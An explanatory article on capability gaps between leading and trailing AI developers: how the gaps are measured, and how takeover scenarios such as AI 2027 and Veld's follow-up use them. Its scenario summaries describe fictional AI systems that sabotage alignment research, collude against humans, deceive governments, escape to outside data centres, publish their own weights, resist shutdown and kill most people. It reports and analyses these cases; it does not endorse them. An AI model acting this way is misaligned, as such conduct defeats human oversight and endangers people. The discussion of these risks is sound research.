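# Capability gaps between leading and trailing AI developers in takeover scenarios

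## What a lead between AI developers is

A lead between AI developers is how far one developer's most capable AI systems are ahead of another's. People usually give it in months; for example, they often say that Chinese laboratories are about half a year behind American ones. The developers are the few companies that train the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time, and the frontier is that model's level of capability.

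Investors follow these leads, and so do researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. These researchers have written detailed scenarios in which AI systems end up in control of the world, and in some of them much depends on how many months separate the leader from the developers behind it. In AI 2027, a scenario that reaches superhuman AI at the end of 2027, the leading American company has to decide whether to stop using a system that its own researchers have caught lying, while China is only a few months behind.

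The "few months" in that story is an assumption. If someone runs real models through the same tests and finds one four months behind another, that figure is evidence, but only about released models. The two are easy to confuse because both are given in months.

### Takeover, misalignment and control

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) defines *AI takeover* as a situation in which AI systems with goals people would not want make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition is wider than the word "takeover" suggests, because it includes takeovers that are gradual and nonviolent. Governments and companies could hand one task after another to systems that do the work better than people, and find at the end that they no longer make any important decisions.

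A related term is *loss of control*, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A program that copied itself across the internet and that nobody could shut down would fit this description, but it would not amount to a takeover if it never decided anything important.

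A system is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers intended. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower definition suits takeover scenarios better, because the worry there is a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. Such a system might behave well for a long time, because if it understands that disobedience would get it retrained or switched off, obeying serves its goals for as long as people can still do either.

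An actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* when it is far enough ahead to take control of the world if it chose to. The actor could be a company, a state or an AI system. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, points out that an actor with this advantage might not take control, because it might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail. How large the advantage would have to be is an open question.

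*Polarity* is the number of parties in control at the end. An outcome is unipolar if one actor or system holds control and multipolar if several do. An AI takeover can be either, and so can an outcome in which people stay in charge. For example, one government could have an obedient superintelligence, or five governments could each have one.

### Four gaps

The leading developer's closest competitor is often another lab in the same country. It has comparable computing power and hires from the same pool of researchers, who take what they know with them when they change companies. The two companies care most about the gap between them, but outsiders have only a limited view of it.

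Another gap separates the leader from the best *open-weight model*, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. They largely determine what it produces, so whoever has them can run the model. Leading developers mostly keep theirs private and sell access. ("Open source" is a stricter label that also covers such things as training data and code, though people disagree about its exact definition.) This gap is roughly the delay before a new capability becomes available to everyone.

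Scenarios also include the gap between the leader and foreign developers, which in practice is between American and Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that this gap has averaged seven months since 2023. Governments can affect it directly through chip export controls or espionage. It partly overlaps with the open-weight gap, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. However, Alibaba sells access to some of its models without publishing the weights, and the American company OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, though it keeps its best models closed.

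The remaining gap is within a single company, between its best internal model and its best released one. A developer trains and tests a model, and may use it for its own research, before releasing it, if it does so at all. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

This internal gap makes the others harder to measure, because outsiders can compare only the models that companies release. Suppose a follower releases a model at some capability level four months after the leader did. If the leader had kept its model in-house for three months before release, and the follower had kept its own for one, then the follower was actually 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months behind. If both hold their models back equally long, the time between releases equals the real gap.

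Some trailing developers are *fast followers*, which reproduce frontier capabilities soon after the leader, often by learning from its work. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), several other laboratories had their own within months. One way to follow fast is *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

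### Months, capability and inputs

A lead can be measured in months or in ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the same lead both ways, finding the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones and 8 points behind on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. The 8 points are a *capability gap*, the difference in ability between two systems on the same date. Epoch AI compared this gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about the same size.

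A lead in months is the time since the leader had a model that matched the follower's current one, while a lead in points is the gap between their current best models. Using another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, with 51 points, matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had 60 points, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months or 9 points behind. Both measures also depend on which abilities the tests cover. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its comparisons, gives 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

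Converting a lead from points into months requires knowing how fast the developers are progressing, and that speed can change. Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating up the same ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the analogy, distance represents the number of ideas that one project has and the other lacks.

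A developer can also lead in inputs, the things it needs to make progress. The main one is compute, the processing power for training models, running experiments and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower can try to make up for having less compute with cleverer methods, but these close the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader.

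Inputs are a poor guide to how two developers' capabilities compare today. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and its openly speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times that. Yet R1 reached several of the same test scores as o1-preview, the early version of o1, only 4.3 months after it did. A lead in inputs does affect how fast each developer can advance from here.

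AI itself is becoming an input of this kind, because developers use their models to do research on the next ones. The *AI R&D progress multiplier* is how many times faster a developer makes algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 4, a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in four months without AI help.

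### Historical lag and catch-up time

Even "four months behind" has two meanings, and they can differ a good deal.

*Historical lag* is the number of months between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. Both events are in the past, so anyone with the test results can calculate it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, which gives the 4.3 months above. *Catch-up time* is the number of months the follower will need from now to reach the leader's present level, so it has to be forecast.

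The 2026 analysis *How far behind are open models* makes the same distinction, using the terms "backward-looking" and "forward-looking". It acknowledges that people mostly want to know the forward-looking gap, but the data can measure only the backward-looking one. The measured gaps quoted so far from Epoch AI and yaroslavvb are also historical lags.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A leader gains 2 points a month on some index. A follower has less compute and gains 1 point a month. (Half the compute need not mean half the speed; the numbers are only there to keep the sums easy.)

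| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Historical lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | 96 | 4 points | 2 months | 4 months |
| 1 May | 108 | 100 | 8 points | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1 January, a year on | 124 | 108 | 16 points | 8 months | 16 months |

On 1 May the follower reaches 100 points, the leader's level on 1 January. Its historical lag is therefore 4 months, which is the figure a newspaper would report. But the leader is now at 108, and the follower, gaining 1 point a month, needs another 8 months to reach that level.

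With steady speeds the arithmetic is short. If the capability gap is *g* points, the leader gains *a* points a month and the follower gains *b*, then

historical lag = *g* / *a*, and catch-up time = *g* / *b*.

On 1 May, the historical lag is 8/2 = 4 months and the catch-up time is 8/1 = 8 months. The historical lag depends on the leader's speed and the catch-up time on the follower's, so the two are equal only when both developers move equally fast. Real progress is less steady, since scores jump when a company releases something, but the two measures still depend on different developers' speeds.

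In the table, the 8 months of catch-up time on 1 May reappear as 8 months of historical lag the following January, when the follower reaches 108. Both measures cover the same interval, but catch-up time is dated from its start and historical lag from its end. Historical lag can therefore look reassuringly stable, or alarmingly short, for some time after the follower's prospects have changed.

Catch-up time can also be shorter than historical lag. A follower knows that the capability is possible, which the leader did not, and may be able to copy part of the method. In the extreme case, the follower steals the leader's weights and catches up almost immediately, regardless of its historical lag.

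Catch-up time is how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. In the example, the follower reaches 108 in January, but by then the leader is at 124. The follower draws level only if it speeds up or the leader slows down or stops. If the leader had stopped on 1 May, the follower would have drawn level 8 months later, in January.

### Why the size of a lead matters

The most practical question about a lead is how long the leading developer could pause before a rival had an equally capable system. Suppose the leader finds signs that its newest system is misaligned. It could halt development, or go back to an older system and spend some months on safety work. A rival may keep developing during that time because it has found no such signs or has not looked for them.

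The size of a lead can also affect how many misaligned systems exist at once. If one developer is far ahead, it may be the only one with a dangerous system. If several developers are close together and nobody has learned to make such systems reliably share human goals, several may have misaligned systems at about the same time, and those systems may have different goals from each other. In one of the two endings of AI 2027, a misaligned Chinese superintelligence exists alongside a more powerful American one that obeys its makers, and the Americans have to bargain with the Chinese system.

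The size of a lead can also affect polarity, meaning whether one actor or several hold control. A developer or system that is far enough ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone else could prevent it. With a smaller lead, it might have to share control with the others or fight them for it. Scenario writers disagree about where the line between these cases falls and whether months are the right unit for drawing it.

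## How recent takeover scenarios track the months between developers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tracks which of its fictional developers is ahead, and by how much, almost month by month. The five authors based these numbers, which are guesses, on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They trust the scenario much more up to the end of 2026 than after it. From 2027 on, AI systems speed up AI research so much that extrapolating past trends is not much help. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they depict.

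The leader in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, an invented American company. AI 2027 imagines the other developers as "3–9 months behind" in late 2025. OpenBrain's main foreign competitor is DeepCent, which stands in for DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other strong Chinese developers.

### From 2025 to the vote

In late 2025 OpenBrain's best public model is Agent-0, but the company already has a better one, Agent-1, in-house. By early 2026 several rivals have released models that match or beat Agent-0, one of them open-weight, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Agent-1 also speeds up OpenBrain's AI R&D progress by a factor of 1.5. Competitors get a smaller speedup from their own models, so from this point OpenBrain's lead helps it stay ahead.

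In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, a mixture of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips roughly three years behind the frontier. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that DeepSeek's R1 came out only a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1, but argues that the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 for a few months before it launched o1. The six-month gap is therefore presumably between the models DeepCent and OpenBrain have, rather than the ones they have released.

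The Chinese government responds by pooling its researchers and chips and planning to steal OpenBrain's weights. Its spies think they can do this perhaps once before OpenBrain tightens security, so the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. It waits, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept from the public and which triples the company's rate of algorithmic progress.

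The theft narrows OpenBrain's lead over China but does not eliminate it. OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March, and by June its multiplier is 10. DeepCent, which has been training the stolen model further, reaches 10 in August, when OpenBrain is already at 25. *AI 2027* puts DeepCent two months behind at this point, which matches the time since OpenBrain's multiplier was 10. That lag measures how long ago OpenBrain was at DeepCent's current level, and *AI 2027* projects that the gap will grow because DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute. China has also just lost its last spy in OpenBrain.

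In July, the trailing American companies release systems that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Unless they have something better in-house, they are about six months behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent is its closest pursuer. A year earlier, DeepCent was no closer than a typical American rival. The American companies lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President is already on OpenBrain's side. OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that is still far better than anything its rivals sell.

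In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to about 50. Its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging some of the alignment research it has been given. The team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide in October whether to shelve Agent-4.

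The argument against slowing down is that it would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The committee knows how long its lead is but not how long a pause would last, because the safety team wants to stop until it has finished its tests and worked out what is going on. The story splits at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 for slowing down in one ending and 6–4 against it in the other.

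### The race ending

If the committee votes to carry on, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

By November DeepCent is three months behind. The wider gap makes China more eager for a treaty and the Americans less so. China's leader sees that a sufficiently advanced AI would let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. He therefore offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leadership asks the President why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees that it shouldn't.

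In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, by the middle of 2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best human minds in every field and has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, was only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. It is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two systems agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each then tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries respond with an arms race in which AI systems run the factories.

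In 2029 the two systems propose that America and China replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People believe it will want both countries to flourish, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two systems. It waits until it has no serious opposition, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

Agent-5 agrees to share control even though it has a longer lead than OpenBrain had in October, because neither AI wants to fight the other. How they divide control makes no difference to the people they kill. AI 2027 leaves out the details of the Chinese system's goals because, according to a footnote, they "didn't seem important".

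### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work and catch them contradicting each other. These contradictions are enough for OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, must reason in readable English, which makes it much easier to monitor but much less useful. Its multiplier is 20, whereas Agent-4's had reached 70.

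In October, OpenBrain builds a worse model than the one it had in September, while DeepCent continues its own development. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead. In January, it has Safer-2, which is transparent, aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The detour has delayed OpenBrain by about three months, slightly more than its original lead.

The Americans stay ahead because they have more compute. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, against about 10% for DeepCent. Earlier in the decade a few very good researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips, but now AI systems do all the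 research on both sides, so more chips mean more research. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by another 25%, and later by 40%. In February 2028 OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

DeepCent, meanwhile, is in the same position OpenBrain was in October. It knows about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government orders it to adopt a quick fix that some experts vouch for, and the fix fails. OpenBrain is also under pressure in April, when it is about to hand its research over to the superintelligent Safer-4. Some of its alignment researchers beg for more time but do not get it, because DeepCent is too close.

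In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what it would get for betraying the country. The two systems divide the resources of space according to their power, so Safer-4 and the Americans, who are stronger, get most of them. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and is even willing to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, enforces the deal under cover of a public peace treaty. Safer-4 reports all this accurately to the White House, whereas DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030 protests break out in China, the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the government falls.

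Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point, though they do not recommend it as a plan. Besides a two-month lead, this second ending requires that the President be able to take over the chips of five companies within weeks, that the alignment researchers succeed by January, and that Agent-4 accept being shut down. Kokotajlo has since called Agent-4's acceptance a flaw in the story, because he thinks such a system would probably find some way to resist.

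### A closer race among the Americans

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals do little besides release models, lobby and, in one ending, give up their chips. One critic thought this was a serious mistake because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together, and the competition between them was too important to leave out. The critic also doubted that the gaps would widen once the leader's AI began speeding up its own research. Followers would benefit from the leader's progress, the critic argued, because researchers change jobs and talk at parties, laboratories publish results, and spies steal what isn't published.

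Kokotajlo replied that over the previous six months he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised, and that this counted against the scenario. He still thought a single front-runner was a reasonable guess. Even if the companies were level because OpenAI had faltered, he expected one of them to lead by a couple of months again within a few years, through regression to the mean.

That defence is not very strong, because it assumes that having a clear leader is normal. The industry is young enough that OpenAI's early dominance may have been the exception. A couple of months is also below the scenario's own range of 3 to 9 months.

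The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written by Steven Veld, explores how the nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, would go if the developers were closer together. Going into 2027, OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. Veld keeps *AI 2027*'s dates but makes one other large change by having Agent-4 fight back.

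The one-month gap does not last. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph make their models more capable by letting them reason in a form that people cannot read, while Elaris sticks to readable text for longer and falls behind. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers take its weights when they next try to steal some. At DeepCent, Agent-4 and the Chinese model, Deep-1, help each other. In late October the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and within weeks the United States is behind China for the first time. Agent-4 escapes to data centres around the world before DeepCent freezes its copies of the model, and on 5 November it publishes its weights. Any government with enough chips can now run what was the leading American model weeks earlier, and more than a dozen governments do.

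The Americans recover much as they do in *AI 2027*. Elaris has already absorbed NeuroMorph, and its model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned. The government sells Elaris most of OpenBrain's compute, and by December the United States is narrowly ahead again. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect it to shrink as Elara-3 improves. They offer a deal in which humans keep Earth, but Elara-3 and its allies get only a quarter of the rest of the universe. These terms are much worse than Safer-4's in the slowdown ending, even though the American side would probably win a war here too. Elara-3 accepts them because it wants to avoid deaths from a war, and the other two systems know this.

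Veld expects a narrow race to increase some risks and reduce others. Each company is more reluctant to slow down, which makes the race more dangerous. Companies also release powerful models sooner, to earn revenue and attract investors, and this alerts the public and the government. In the story, a NeuroMorph model causes four deaths in a hospital, and the outcry prepares people to take the later warnings about Agent-4 seriously. A narrow race also leads to a wider variety of models, which makes it more likely that at least one company gets alignment right and that another gets it wrong.

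Veld also makes alignment slightly easier and the government somewhat more competent, so the scenario doesn't isolate the effect of a one-month gap. In *AI 2027*, when the committee shuts down Agent-4, it has to go back to an older model and build a new one. In Veld's version, the government can instead switch to a mostly aligned system of nearly the same generation that an American rival already has.

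### When it happens

The authors have also revised their dates. In July 2025 they pushed back their forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. A note added to *AI 2027* that November explains that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches people in all areas, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The forecasts have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project reported in a 2026 update that Kokotajlo had brought forward his median for automated coding from late 2029.

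A change of date would affect the gap with China in particular. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project argues that China will be short of chips if the decisive period is 2027 to 2028, because its chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up. If American enforcement of export controls stays mediocre, China may be making significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, while strict enforcement could delay that until the late 2030s. AI Futures Project accepts that China will be in a strong position if the rapid acceleration of AI research comes only in the 2030s. DeepCent's shortage of compute, which is so important in both endings, is therefore partly a result of setting the story in 2027.

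### Scenarios that treat the gap differently

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government feels unable to slow down alone for fear of China, so it proposes that both countries slow down together and inspect each other. China accepts partly because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie. The two countries set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it at the same rate.

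When the United States and China are level, the key figure is how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Inspectors could locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and the planners assume that, in the worst case, China has hidden the rest and is using them to train a military AI. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to succeed, which sets one limit on how long the pause can safely last. They also worry about economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years. The agreement therefore confines AI-driven growth to zones that both sides monitor.

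*AI 2040* also sketches some alternatives, listed in a summary by the website Timewell. Plan B is to sabotage China, Plan C is to spend some of the lead on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is to halt indefinitely. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is roughly Plan C with some of Plan B added, and its race ending is Plan D.

Two other sets of scenarios deal with similar gaps, though they are not takeover stories of this kind. Anthropic has published two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 to argue that democracies must stay ahead. It describes the democracies' present lead in compute as substantial, but says that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. The Brussels think tank CFG arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and notes that neither dimension is precisely defined.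 A scenario's position on these dimensions does not show how long a leader could pause without losing its lead.

| Scenario | Gaps between developers | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Other developers 3–9 months behind in late 2025; China about 6 months in mid-2026 and 2 months in August 2027 | Whether OpenBrain shelves a suspect system; what terms the two countries' AIs agree on |
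| Veld's scenario | Two American rivals 1 month behind and China over 6 months at the start of 2027 | Whether another company has a safer system ready; who is ahead after the shutdown |
| *AI 2040* | A treaty keeps the United States and China level | How long both can wait before a hidden project becomes dangerous |
| Anthropic | A substantial democratic lead in compute; Chinese models "not far behind" | Which political systems shape the rules for AI |
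| CFG | Degree of concentration, shown as an approximate position on a chart | Which of the five futures applies |

*AI 2027* and Veld's scenario differ most on the American rivals and very little on China, which starts about six months behind in both. In both, China's DeepCent gains on the leader by obtaining American weights or while the Americans are shutting a system down, never by doing research faster than they do.

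## How the gaps are measured and how large they are

Researchers who test real models also find China roughly half a year behind. They put all the models on one scale and count the months since the leader first reached the follower's present score.

### From test scores to months

Measuring the gaps on a common scale is difficult because a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks with a score, is useful only for a while. At first most models fail nearly all of it, and later the good ones pass nearly all of it, so it no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's expected score at any level of the index. When the curve is steep, models go from failing to passing within a few index points, so the benchmark can tell models apart over a narrower range than one with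 a shallow curve. Old and new models can then share a scale even though different tests suit them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

For example, in May 2026 Epoch AI published a score of 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released on 20 April. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scored 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scored 153.5. Closed models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days after that, so it was five months behind at release.

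That figure holds only for the day of release. Until a better open-weight model appears, the lag grows by a day every day, and by 28 May it was 191 days. Epoch AI therefore averages the lag over every day of a period. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average is four months.

Four months is less than the example would suggest because Epoch AI can count an open-weight model as level with a closed one even if its estimated score is lower. Every score has a margin of error, and Kimi K2.6's runs from 148 to 159. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the index each time. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI instead requires the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, as in the example above, the average lag rises to six months.

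### How far behind open-weight models are

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months, and in May 2026 it found an average of four months. The first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months, so comparing them gives little evidence of a trend.

The gaps in points, about 7 in October and 8 in May (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), are even harder to compare because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3 had 144 points in the October data and 147 in the May data, while GPT-5 had 150 in both. The gap between the two models halved even though neither model had changed.

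Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months (8/14 of a year), which is closer to the stricter six-month figure than to the headline figure of four months. The same gain would have taken nearly twice as long in 2023 because, according to Epoch AI, progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024.

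*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure, using a different combined scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Raschka gives no margin of error, but several earlier flagship releases were also between two and six months behind at launch.

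The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind, three months further behind than the best Chinese open-weight model. The "open-weight lag" is therefore currently the lag of a Chinese company.

Governments pay particular attention to hacking, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and a smaller number of long simulated attacks on computer networks. The lag was larger on the long attacks, but AISI considers them weaker evidence, partly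 because there are few of them and partly because a model that gets stuck may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The 6-to-7-month gap that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 is for GLM-5.3, a newer model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Epoch AI measured it with a cyber version of the ECI, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack.

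The tests may partly explain why the newer model's lag is at the top of AISI's range. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was also about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. A follower that had not matched it by mid-October was at least about six months behind, however much it had improved since the summer.

### American and Chinese developers

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. The American government's estimate is slightly higher. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests prominent Chinese models soon after they come out. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI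 tested in April 2026, replaced it as the most capable. CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5, and considers that gap typical of the American lead over China.

CAISI borrows its method, item response theory, from the statistics of school exams. Each model is a student with an ability θ, and each task is an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

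*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. CAISI can't observe either quantity directly, so it estimates them by finding the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. For V4 Pro, the table covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with equal weight for cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then sets the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

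On this scale GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%.

News reports often give the gap with China as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the figure at about 3% by October.

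These percentages are differences in score, and a small difference can correspond to a long lag. In CAISI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions that the best models have nearly mastered, GPT-5.5 got 96% and V4 Pro got 90%. V4 Pro's score was only about 6% lower, though CAISI puts the model eight months behind.

### The leading laboratories

The gaps between the leading American laboratories are smaller and have shrunk over time. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has kept the top place for much more than three months. OpenAI's o1 has held it second longest, after OpenAI's own GPT-4. These periods don't exactly measure a company's lead over its rivals, because a model can lose the top place to a successor from the same company.

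In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 159 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, Google was a little over two months behind OpenAI, Anthropic under three and Meta under four. Even the order is uncertain, because the margins of error overlap, running from 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 151 to 164 for Muse Spark.

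By December, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index that Raschka used, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered the company's main ranking in second place in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

New models now come out so often that a short lead may only mean that one company released most recently. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since agents became the main product. In the two periods before that, the averages were 120 and 213 days.

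These gaps are closer to the one month that Veld assumes between American rivals than to the 3 to 9 months in *AI 2027*. The comparison is rough because both scenarios include unreleased models.

### Why the estimates differ

Four groups measured GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for the model's overall and cyber capabilities, and AISI's two kinds of cyber test also gave different lags.

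| Who measured | What they tested | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General index of current benchmarks | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Coding, research and office work by agents | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
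| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The longest lag is twice the shortest, partly because the lags were measured on different skills. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall, but Epoch AI's figures for 2026 show a longer lag in cyber than in general capability. Open-weight models are also weak at visual and spatial reasoning. In September 2026, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at interpreting photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

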